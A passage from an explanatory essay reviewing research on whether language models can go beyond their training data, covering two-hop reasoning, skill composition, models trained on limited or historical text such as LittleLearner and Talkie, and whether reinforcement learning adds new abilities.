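One commenter on Treutlein and colleagues' post about the paper found the results unsurprising, because GPT-3.5 could work with an expression such as "x − 176" before fine-tuning. Each training example might slightly strengthen the link between the new name and that existing concept, until the model reliably associated the two. Everything the model could then do with the function would have come from pretraining. Another participant replied that the models learned to predict the training data much more reliably than they learned to define the function, so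 learning to predict the data did not automatically give them the other abilities.

The commenter's explanation also fits the city experiment, since GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris. Finding the one familiar concept that fits thousands of scattered measurements is useful, and a person would find it tedious. But it is closer to recognising something known than to discovering something new. Another commenter suggested that a model could build further patterns on the ones it had inferred, and so move far from its training data. GPT-3.5 showed little sign of this, given its weak results when combining two new functions.

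Later work showed that models can infer other kinds of things. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations* recounts that models fine-tuned to choose risky options could sometimes report that they were risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related inference, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain examples it sees later. The paper suggests that this could explain findings that models learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones once further training data agrees with the reliable ones. A model that can make this inference has a way to choose among its sources even when the text does not label which are trustworthy.

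### Two facts learned apart

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires two facts, and a model that knows both may still fail when it has to answer immediately. A correct answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have read the names John Lennon, Yoko Ono and *Imagine* on the same page many times. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore leave out questions where the first and last names in the chain, here *Imagine* and Yoko Ono, might have appeared together in training.

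Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on pairs of statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included the two-step question with its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. They then asked the models the two-step questions for the other 243 pairs, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

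All four models recalled the individual facts. They did well on the new two-step questions if they could first write an intermediate step, such as "Russ is married to Hay". Without that step, their accuracy was no better than chance. Llama 3's accuracy without written reasoning was higher when both facts had appeared in the same training document or when the prompt supplied them.

Llama 3 also did better when one of the two facts was real. Balesni and colleagues trained it to state that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across many such questions, the model gave the new fact correctly more than 99 per cent of the time and the real one about 65 per cent of the time. It answered about 20 per cent of the two-step questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. That is a weak result, but the model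 could not have memorised the answers. The researchers were surprised that it did better than with two invented facts, and they did not explain why.

An experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggests an explanation. They trained a small eight-layer network from scratch on made-up facts. Every fact appeared in training on its own, but only some also appeared inside two-step questions. The network eventually reached perfect accuracy on new questions when both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. Later in training, it also improved on questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own. But when the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

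A network's layers process text in a fixed order. In a two-step question, the lower layers work out the intermediate name, and the upper layers then have to look up a fact about it. But when the network learns that fact as a separate statement, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only turn the result into a word, so the upper layers never learn to use the fact.

Llama 3 had learned who created Scala during pretraining, where that fact may often have served as the second step in a longer chain. The birthplaces of the invented spouses were not in the pretraining data, so they could not have played that role. If large language models work like the small network, this would explain the difference that puzzled Balesni and colleagues.

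Balesni and colleagues tried storing the facts in the order the model needs them, training the first facts into Llama 3's earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy hardly changed. The later layers had presumably learned to respond to the written name "Hay" rather than to the network's internal representation of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got better results by running the text through the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use every fact available to the first. Having the model write down the intermediate name has a similar effect, because the model then processes the name from its first layer onwards.

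Models can also learn to combine facts without written steps, though *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) finds that this takes a lot of training data. Balesni and colleagues tested models available by 2024, and their comparison on real-world facts suggests that the gap between answering with and without written steps may shrink in larger models. Failing to combine facts without written steps limits performance less when a model can write out its reasoning. It matters more during training, when a model that reads one fact in January's news and another in an old textbook has no chance to write down what follows from the two.

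### Noticing what to combine

A model can know each fact reliably and still fail to combine them. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tested open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about the order of historical events. They counted a question only if the model correctly answered each sub-question and was right about each fact under several wordings. Three models knew about the same share of the individual facts, but they failed on 0, 12 and 47 per cent of the questions that needed two facts. Every model failed on at least two thirds of the questions that needed six.

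These percentages come from small samples, only 17 to 25 two-fact questions per model, and include some formatting errors. Written reasoning cut the failures by a factor of three to five. In a separate test, the researchers put all the necessary facts about invented families, places and numbers into the prompt. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered every sub-question correctly for 36 of 165 questions but got the main question wrong for 32 of those 36, so looking up the facts could not have been the problem.

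Models sometimes fail at a task because they do not recognise it as a combination of simpler ones. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 12 open models examples of two simple operations. An asterisk before two words meant replacing each with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words meant swapping them, so "Sad Less #" became "Less Sad". The correct answer to "* Rich Humble #" was "Proud Poor". Some prompts also included a few examples of the combined operation.

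More examples of the combined operation helped, but more examples of the simple operations usually made the models worse at combining them. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5 per cent when the number of examples of each simple operation rose from 2 to 30. The models tended to find examples that shared a symbol with the question, then carry out only the operation in those examples. Adding the intermediate result to the combined examples did not reliably help, because the models could still apply an operation at the wrong step. Performance improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote the simple examples as combined ones with a step missing, which showed the models where each operation belonged. So written steps help mainly when the model can tell which operation to apply at each step.

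Guo, Zhu and colleagues found a similar weakness in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025). Models that could conclude from two premises that Socrates is mortal tended to guess at random when the prompt also contained irrelevant premises. A small network trained on such problems also guessed for a long time, then abruptly reached 100 per cent accuracy. Larger models can sometimes work out the combination themselves. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), the prompts gave Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, only the two ends of a chain of facts. A puzzle of this type might pair each national park with the capital of its country without naming the country. The model needed more examples than for a one-step relation, but reached high accuracy with 20.

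The hardest part of discovery may be recognising which combinations are useful. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them worthless. In each of these tests, researchers choose the pair in advance and write a question about it, as someone had to do for the hypothetical statute on encryption software. A model that answers every such question correctly might still never generate one unprompted.

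### Filling the gap between two extremes

Image generators allow a cleaner test of interpolation because researchers can remove a whole range of examples from the data. Deschenaux, Krawczuk and colleagues (2024) distinguish interpolation from composition in *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations*. A model composes if it has seen red circles and blue squares and then draws a red square. It interpolates if it has seen only pure red and pure blue and then draws purple.

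They used diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. They filtered a large collection of celebrity photographs with several classifiers (programs that label pictures), keeping only faces with a clear smile or clearly no smile. The model trained on these faces could still generate faces with a slight smile.

To get these pictures, the researchers changed how they sampled from the model but not how they trained it. Normally a classifier steers the process towards one label, such as "smiling". They steered it towards both labels at once, which favours images with a high value of

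p(image) × P(smiling | image)ᵃ × P(not smiling | image)ᵇ

where p(image) comes from the diffusion model and a and b set the strength of each label. Suppose both are 1. For a broad smile that the classifier rates at 0.99, the last two factors multiply to about 0.01. For a slight smile rated at 0.5, they multiply to 0.25. The diffusion model's own factor keeps the result looking like a face.

This is good evidence that a network can produce something from a region its training data skipped, although the filter may have let a few slight smiles through. It also shows that ordinary sampling may not be enough to bring out the ability. However, a slight smile lies between the two extremes in the data. The chess equivalent would be learning from players rated 1000 and 2000 and then playing like someone rated 1500, whereas superhuman play would lie beyond the upper end of the data.

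### Predicting orbits without the law

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would appear, but Isaac Newton's laws also applied to cannonballs and tides. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) describes how Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues used this contrast to test whether a model that predicts well has also learned the structure behind its data and can use it for a different task. For example, the models trained on orbits that *If Anyone Builds It* mentioned predicted accurately but failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Vafa said that "even for something like basic mechanics" there seemed to be a long way to go.

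The models did better with simpler worlds. In one test, a frog moves along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". A model could reconstruct the frog's position from the calls alone when there were only a few pads, but it did worse as the number of pads grew. Models trained on the board game Othello accurately predicted which moves the rules allowed, but were bad at inferring the full arrangement of the pieces.

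These results weaken the argument from Tycho Brahe's records of Mars, because a model can predict well without having learned the laws of motion. Vafa stressed that the study tested whether models had progressed from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they ever could.

GPT-3.5 identified Paris from distances because it had been trained on text about Paris and could connect the measurements to what it had learned. A network trained only on orbits has no concept of gravitation to connect the orbits to, so it would have to form one. In Vafa and Mullainathan's tests, models did something comparable only in the simplest worlds.

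## Models trained on deliberately limited data

The networks that failed to find Newton's laws were trained only on orbits. A fairer test would train a model on an ordinary range of text up to some limit, then test it on material beyond that limit. Researchers have set the limit by difficulty, removing all text above a certain school level, and by date, removing all text written after a certain year. The limit, such as the end of primary school or the year 1913, stands in for the human level. Because the researchers know roughly what the model has not read, these experiments come closest to training a model on human-level text and looking for superhuman performance.

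### A model with a primary education

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, set the limit at the end of American elementary school, when pupils are about eleven. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tried to remove everything that schools teach after Grade 5. One filter dropped any page where more than 5 per cent of the words were rated as usually learned after the age of 12. They then had a language model grade a sample of pages against the school curriculum, and trained cheaper programs to grade the rest in the same way. Having the language model grade every page would have cost about 46 million dollars. Two more filters removed pages with algebraic notation or terms typical of higher grades.

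The filters throw away a lot of suitable text to keep advanced text out. On a collection of graded school readings, they kept none of the passages above Grade 5 and only about 35 per cent of the elementary ones. On another collection, of 6,000 passages at a more advanced level, they kept 2.48 per cent, and the researchers judged that only three of the kept passages contained ideas that were too advanced. A search of the finished corpus for 126 advanced terms found matches in 0.09 per cent of passages. If those passages are of average length, they contain about 80 million of the corpus's 88 billion tokens. However, a term can appear in a passage without being explained there.

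Li and colleagues trained LittleLearner, a 5-billion-parameter model, on this corpus, and a control model of the same size and design on unfiltered pages from the same collection. When LittleLearner fails at something the control can do, the missing text is therefore a more likely reason than the size of the network or the length of training.

When asked what gravity is, LittleLearner answered that it is the force that pulls everything down, while the control began to state the inverse-square law. LittleLearner described Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum mechanics, as a cat with two faces.

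### Inside the limit and beyond it

The main test used computer-generated mathematics problems sorted by school grade. LittleLearner roughly matched the control up to Grade 5, but the gap then widened and was large by Grade 8. In a side experiment with 2-billion-parameter models, the restricted model solved 1.1 per cent of the problems above Grade 5 at the first attempt, and the unrestricted model solved 4.6 per cent. When the researchers split numbers into single digits, which makes arithmetic easier for a network, these scores rose to 1.8 and 10.3 per cent.

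Li and colleagues then tried several ways of improving the restricted model:

| Change | Problems up to Grade 5 | Problems beyond Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing the network from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters | Large gains | Some gains in Grades 6 and 7, almost none in Grade 8 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Clear gains | Small gains, well below the control's |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Slight gains | None |
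| An explanation of the method in the prompt | None | None |

At the smallest size, LittleLearner outperformed the control on elementary problems, perhaps because none of its limited capacity was used for algebra or calculus. This advantage disappeared at larger sizes.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of LittleLearner on elementary problems and another on problems from all grades. The two did equally well on problems beyond Grade 5, which suggests that training on harder problems did not raise the model's limit. However, the researchers repeatedly narrowed the training set to problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. This removed problems that it never solved, so it had little chance to learn from those furthest beyond its earlier training.

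The test of worked examples is also less decisive than it looks. The paper describes three examples for each type of problem, but its appendix mentions handwritten solutions only for 43 elementary types, so it is unclear how often the prompt included a solution that used one of the harder methods.

Allowing many attempts at each problem did not close the gap either. Both models' scores almost stopped rising after about 100 attempts. After 1,024 attempts, LittleLearner had solved fewer than half as many Grade 8 problems as the control according to the main text, and about two thirds as many according to the appendix. Even the lower figure may overstate its ability, because some correct answers could be lucky guesses. The researchers removed types of problem with fewer than 30 possible answers, but a program guessing at random among 30 answers would almost certainly find the right one within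 1,024 tries.

### Harder problems and unfamiliar ideas

Li and colleagues conclude that, in the settings they tested, the pretraining data determined the highest level the models could reach. The implications for superhuman performance depend on how Grade 8 problems differ from Grade 5 problems. Some later problems need larger numbers or more steps, while others need ideas and notation that the filters removed, such as letters for unknown numbers. The researchers checked that the later problems were no harder to read, but they used formulas based on word and sentence length, which don't account for unfamiliar symbols.

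Training on everything people have written already gives a model all the notation that people know. To outperform the best tax lawyer, it might only need to carry out familiar steps more reliably and in longer chains. That is more like Grades 6 and 7, whose problems overlap with elementary arithmetic, and the larger models did improve on those grades. Founding a new branch of physics might require ideas that nobody has had, which is more like Grade 8, where model size made almost no difference.

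The grade in which children learn a skill is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a network. LittleLearner was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first. The questions for one Grade 6 skill, writing and solving equations, only required Grade 3 subtraction, such as working out how many grapes a farmer has left after selling 78 of 414. The researchers therefore left that skill out.

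The people who wrote LittleLearner's corpus were mostly adults writing about simple subjects, and they presumably got most of it right. The chess experiments instead used data from weak players. A corpus of ten-year-olds' homework would test more directly whether a model can surpass the people it learns from.

It is unclear how far the result applies to larger models. The control was trained on advanced material, yet at 2 billion parameters it solved at most about a tenth of the harder problems on the first attempt, so the test might not detect a model that works out the methods for itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models with 5 billion parameters may be worse than the leading models at learning from examples in the prompt. The ability to combine skills, as measured by Skill-Mix, also seems to grow with model size. LittleLearner is good evidence that small models do not go beyond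 their training data by themselves, but it cannot show that a model a hundred times larger would also fail.

### A limit built into a definition

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) make a much broader claim in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They argue that language models of the present kind cannot reliably do tasks beyond a "novelty horizon", however large the models are or however much data they are trained on. A task lies beyond this horizon if its output falls outside the convex hull of the training data, if it requires causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain, or if it concerns something that first became known after the training data ends.

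The definition also states, in brackets, that a task lies beyond the horizon exactly when the model cannot do it reliably. The paper sets out to prove this, so the definition assumes the conclusion. Without the bracketed statement, evidence could refute the claim, and the hull condition fails. Balestriero and colleagues found that networks classify test photographs well even though nearly all of these lie outside the hull of the training photographs.

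The date condition is also too strong. It puts the formula of any crystal discovered after training beyond the horizon, although the models that Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned got some of these formulas right. Nobody can list all the correlations that a large model has learned, so if it succeeds at a causal task, a defender of the horizon can always reply that the reasoning was in the training data. For Kimuya and colleagues, better test scores aren't enough to show that a model has crossed the horizon, because they also require a change to its architecture.

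One experiment used a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. Researchers asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write programs that generate measurements from this circuit, once with only the basic voltages and currents and once with the full laboratory procedure. They then compared the results with real measurements.

The generated data was clearly wrong. Without the procedure, the program calculated voltage and current from each other, so the values fitted Ohm's law to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while the real measurements deviated by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy. With the procedure, all the generated voltages stayed below 0.3 volts, so the data missed the range in which the diodes matter. A good physicist would have avoided these serious errors, but one failure could have many causes. Kimuya and colleagues did not have the model's training data, so they could not check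 that the task lay outside the hull of that data.

No system can know the result of a measurement if it cannot work that result out from its data or its prompt, but this is also true of people.

### Models that stop at a date

Training on old text tests the date condition more directly. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, which is out of copyright in the United States (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its developers want to know how much later events surprise it, whether it can come up with later inventions, and whether it can learn to program.

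In the programming test, the prompt contains a few working programs in Python, a language first released in 1991, and the model has to write a new one. No text from 1930 explains Python, so the model has to rely on the examples and on whatever it has learned about rules and symbols in general. Talkie is compared with a "modern twin" trained on present-day text, just as LittleLearner is compared with the unfiltered model. A correct program is stronger evidence that a model understands programming if it differs more from the examples. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign may be enough to solve one problem, but it is weak evidence of understanding.

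Michael Hla's smaller model, GPT-1900, learned from text written before 1900. Hla tested it on the evidence that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913, the last year before the First World War. They also compared several historical models with modern ones on three multiple-choice tests. The two ARC tests consist of school science questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on each:

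| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% | 32% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% | 36% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% | 50% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% | 66% |

Talkie only slightly outperforms GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with about an eighth as many parameters. This is partly because the questions use modern language and assume modern knowledge. But the historical models were also trained on much less text than modern ones. TypewriterLM was trained on about two and a half passes through a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Gemma 2B, a small modern model that Li and colleagues used for comparison, was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

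The available text is also unevenly spread across subjects. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's corpus, and papers of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, make up 0.13 per cent. Many scans contain errors, such as words split at the end of a line, which the researchers could only partly repair.

### Later text in old books

A scanned book from 1850 often includes much later text, such as library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' names and notes by modern editors. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that produced the words "Digitized by Google". They also report that Talkie correctly identified the American president of 1936, although its data should end in 1930. This could be a lucky guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York by 1930, but Talkie's developers had trouble keeping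 later text out of the corpus.

Modern knowledge can also enter when developers train a historical base model to answer questions. Talkie's developers used one version of Claude, Anthropic's modern language model, to judge Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After reinforcement learning, a smaller version of Talkie began to write in the style of internet lists. Using a modern model as the judge could do more harm in a test of discovery, because it might reward answers that happen to resemble later physics.

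Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents. Every word of an answer had to appear in the source passage or on a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". However, a version of Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people then checked them for later knowledge. Modern influence on the answers was therefore much smaller, but not absent.

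To check the cutoff, they gave several models short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the text. Historical models were more surprised by events after their cutoffs, while surprise stayed fairly level over time for a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly worked. But it would not reveal a few stray pages about the photoelectric effect, and those might be enough to spoil a test of whether a model can discover quantum theory.

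Asking a model what it knows is not a reliable way to find out what its training data contained. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese. Its perplexity, another measure of surprise, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet it used phrases such as "I do not know" in only 3.5 per cent of its answers about unfamiliar subjects, compared with 8.3 per cent for familiar ones. In the old texts, officials often use these phrases out of modesty before giving a confident answer. Talkie's answers can also be misleading. When Willison asked it for a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a modern image format, it replied that one "was generated in 1860".

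### The Einstein test

Talkie's developers cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is often called the Einstein test. It can't be used on an ordinary model, because the training data describes the discovery many times.

An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how misleading a test on famous discoveries can be. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two theories was a reinterpretation. For example, Einstein's special relativity reinterpreted equations that Lorentz had explained with an undetectable aether. Three cases came from the history of science and two were invented. The model made 12 attempts at each case in each condition, and guessing would score 50 per cent:

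| Case | With names | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The paper concludes that in these cases the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the theories. Relativity was the exception, apparently because its formula, 1/√(1 − v²), is recognisable even when its quantities are renamed.

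However, this explanation does not fit the invented cases well. The model could not have read about them, but hiding the names still lowered its score on them from 83 to 25 per cent. The names may have helped it to understand the theories as well as to recognise famous ones, or the renamed text may have been harder to follow. The overall score of 48 per cent combines a perfect result on relativity with a worse-than-guessing result of about 35 per cent on the other four cases. One model and five cases are too few to establish why the model failed, but they show why a modern model's account of a famous discovery is poor evidence that the model could have made the discovery itself.

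Historical models avoid this problem if their corpora are clean, but the Einstein test has other weaknesses. By 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so a complete corpus would contain one of the main steps toward general relativity. But he published it in German, and Talkie and TypewriterLM were trained on English text. A model could therefore fail because its training data lacked the physics that Einstein and his colleagues knew.

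Supplying the evidence in the prompt, as in Hla's test, partly solves this problem but also gives away which results matter. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of results to consider and did not know which would overturn their theories, so someone who selects the decisive ones today has already done part of the model's task.

We would also learn little if the present historical models failed to discover quantum theory. GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, and nobody would expect a person at that level to make such a discovery. Success would be more informative, but the researchers would first have to rule out leakage. Even then, the model would have matched one physicist on one problem, not surpassed the best people at general tasks.

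A test using several hundred smaller discoveries from the years after the cutoff would be more useful, because its score could rise gradually with model size and a single leaked page would affect the result much less.

### Whether discovery needs a jump

Some critics argue that no amount of old text would enable a language model to pass. They rely on the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. A gardener who knows that frost blackens dahlias, and that there was a frost last night, can deduce that the dahlias are black. If the dahlias are black after every frost, the gardener can infer the general rule by induction. A gardener who finds them black one morning and supposes there was a frost is using abduction, which means guessing what would explain a surprising fact.

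According to Balani and Panda's *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), Zahavy's *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026) claims that language models can do deduction and induction but not the abductive "jump" behind general relativity. No decisive experimental failure forced Einstein to abandon Newton's theory of gravity. Zahavy thinks the new idea came from imagining what a falling person would feel, and that a system that has only read text cannot do this. He suggests that AI systems may need models of a physical world in which they can act.

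Two replies question whether a body is necessary. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived the same equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. This shows that another route exists, but not that anyone could have taken it in 1911, before quantum field theory existed. Farmer argues that some discoveries consist of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same, and that this needs no physical experience. Einstein's insight may be a very difficult case of this, since it treats the mass that resists acceleration and the mass that gravity acts on as the same quantity.

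Balani and Panda agree that a body is unnecessary, and use Max Planck as their example. In 1900, Planck explained the light that hot objects give off by assuming that they exchange energy only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. The older theory implied that such an object would radiate infinite energy. Balani and Panda argue that neither induction nor deduction could have produced the new assumption, and that Planck made it because keeping the old theory had become too costly. They propose that a system can produce a truly new principle only if

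∂E_cost / ∂ε > 0

where E_cost is the physical cost of a computation and ε is the size of its error. Once its weights are fixed, a language model does not meet this condition, because a wrong answer uses no more energy than a right one.

The history of Planck's discovery fits this argument poorly. In October 1900 he presented a formula that he had found by interpolating between two laws that each worked for part of the spectrum, and it fitted the latest measurements. He derived it from units of energy only in December, after looking for assumptions that would lead to it. Balani and Panda mention this "interpolation formula" and accept that it fitted the data. Planck's new assumption was a great achievement, but he reached it through a search with a known target, and programs can attempt that kind of search too.

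The proposed condition is also hard to connect with what Planck did. An error's size depends on the true answer, which he did not have. He could see that a theory conflicted with measurements, but a program can check for such conflicts too. The hardships that Balani and Panda describe are years of failed attempts and, for the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, professional isolation, which are very different from the energy a single computation uses.

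Balani and Panda's experimental evidence comes from a study of Llama models. The largest model answered every familiar physics question correctly but only 17 per cent of those furthest from its training, while its measured uncertainty hardly changed. Such a model often gives no sign that a question is beyond its ability. This would be a serious handicap in research, but it does not show that the model cannot form a new hypothesis. Balani and Panda have not tested whether a system that meets their condition would do better, and they limit their claim to the physical sciences.

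A benchmark by Sun and Saparov, which Balani and Panda also cite, provides more direct evidence. It tests whether models can find the simplest hypothesis that explains a set of observations in an invented world. Models did well in simple worlds and much worse in more complicated ones, even when they were given examples in the prompt or trained with reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. Because they found good explanations in the simple worlds, the results suggest that their capacity for abduction is limited rather than absent.

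## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. It is the one common stage of training in which nobody has to demonstrate a good answer. Yet it did little to take LittleLearner beyond the level of its training text, and it did not fix the failures of the models that Sun and Saparov tested in complicated invented worlds.

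### Rewarding answers that nobody demonstrated

The developer starts with problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program gives 1 to a correct attempt and 0 to a wrong one. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each score with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If one of five attempts is right, the average is 0.2. The right attempt is 0.8 above average, so training makes it more likely, and the other four are 0.2 below, so training makes them slightly less likely. The model produced the successful reasoning itself, and it may be reasoning that no person would have used.

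Reinforcement learning can reward an answer that nobody demonstrated, but only if the model sometimes produces it. If the model makes five attempts at a problem and all of them fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. An answer with a 1 per cent chance per attempt turns up in about 5 of every 100 groups of five attempts, while an answer with a one-in-a-million chance turns up in about 5 of every million groups.

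The same is true of a single step within a solution. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, analyse how much more common a useful step is among successful attempts than among all attempts. The difference is

p(1 − p)Δ / s

where p is the share of all attempts that contain the step, Δ is how much more often those attempts succeed than the others, and s is the overall success rate. Suppose a model checks its arithmetic in 10 per cent of its attempts, and succeeds in half of those but in only 10 per cent of the rest. Overall it succeeds 14 per cent of the time, and about 36 per cent of its successes include the check. Rewarding successes therefore makes checking more common. If the model never checks, p is zero and so is the difference.

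This limit can move during training, because practice on one problem changes how the model handles others. A model that learns to solve five-step problems reliably may start to solve a few seven-step problems, which training can then reward. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play in this way. But in Go, one of two random players always wins, so training has a win to reward from the first game. Random text almost never contains a correct proof, so a language model needs pretraining before it produces anything to reward.

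### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers usually measure what a model can sometimes do with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 1 per cent chance per attempt, all 128 of 128 attempts fail with probability 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent, so pass@128 is about 72 per cent:

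| Chance per attempt | pass@1 | pass@32 | pass@128 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 28% | 72% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 12% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.13% | 10% |

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 to 95 per cent. The base model already had a 72 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so the ability was there in some form. Someone who saw only one answer from each version could easily think that the trained model had learned something new.

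Showing that an ability was absent is much harder than showing that it was present. If a model fails 128 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Language models give almost every string of text some probability, so no number of failures proves that the chance is zero.

A rise in pass@k at large k doesn't prove that an ability is new either. If training raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1 to 5 per cent, pass@128 rises from 12 to over 99 per cent, although the model has only become more likely to do something it could already do.

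Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k at large k, as they may have done for LittleLearner. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of a base model's successes.

A high pass@k is also useful in practice only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. A programmer with a good test suite can run a base model 128 times and keep the program that passes, but a client with 128 draft contracts may not be able to tell which one is excellent. For tasks like the contract, reinforcement learning that makes rare good answers common is a large practical gain, even if the base model already had the ability.

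### Why base models catch up in some studies

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning adds little comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue et al., 2025). According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025), the earlier paper found that trained models beat their base models when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but that the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew towards values such as 128. Yang Yue and colleagues took this as a sign that the base model still limits what the trained model can do.

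A base model can even overtake the trained one when both get many attempts at each problem. For example, a test might have two problems, each of which the base model solves 5 per cent of the time. After training, the model might always solve the first and never the second. Its pass@1 would rise from 5 to 50 per cent, but its pass@128 would also be 50 per cent, while the base model's would be over 99 per cent. Researchers call this sharpening because training concentrates the model's answers on fewer approaches.

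Other studies found problems that models solved only after reinforcement learning. Qu describes an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who taught models individual functions such as f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and they could use this skill in new settings.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, suggest that part of the disagreement comes from what developers do before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies, and first fine-tuned others on worked solutions.

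After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning raised pass@1 on school word problems from about 2 to 18 per cent and also raised pass@32. Fine-tuning the model first greatly raised pass@32, but subsequent reinforcement learning raised pass@1 while slightly lowering pass@32. Bansal and colleagues think this happened because fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left less to discover.

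This shows that sharpening is not inevitable, but it does not show that the gains were new abilities. The tests stopped at k = 32, where getting the model to use an existing ability more often also raises the score. Some runs from the earliest copies failed to improve, and the main figures omit them. Fine-tuning on about 23 different solutions per problem also gave a higher pass@32 than reinforcement learning, so varied demonstrations covered more problems than the model's own exploration did.

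Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data substantially increased its gains. A model four times larger started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning.

### An experiment that controlled pretraining

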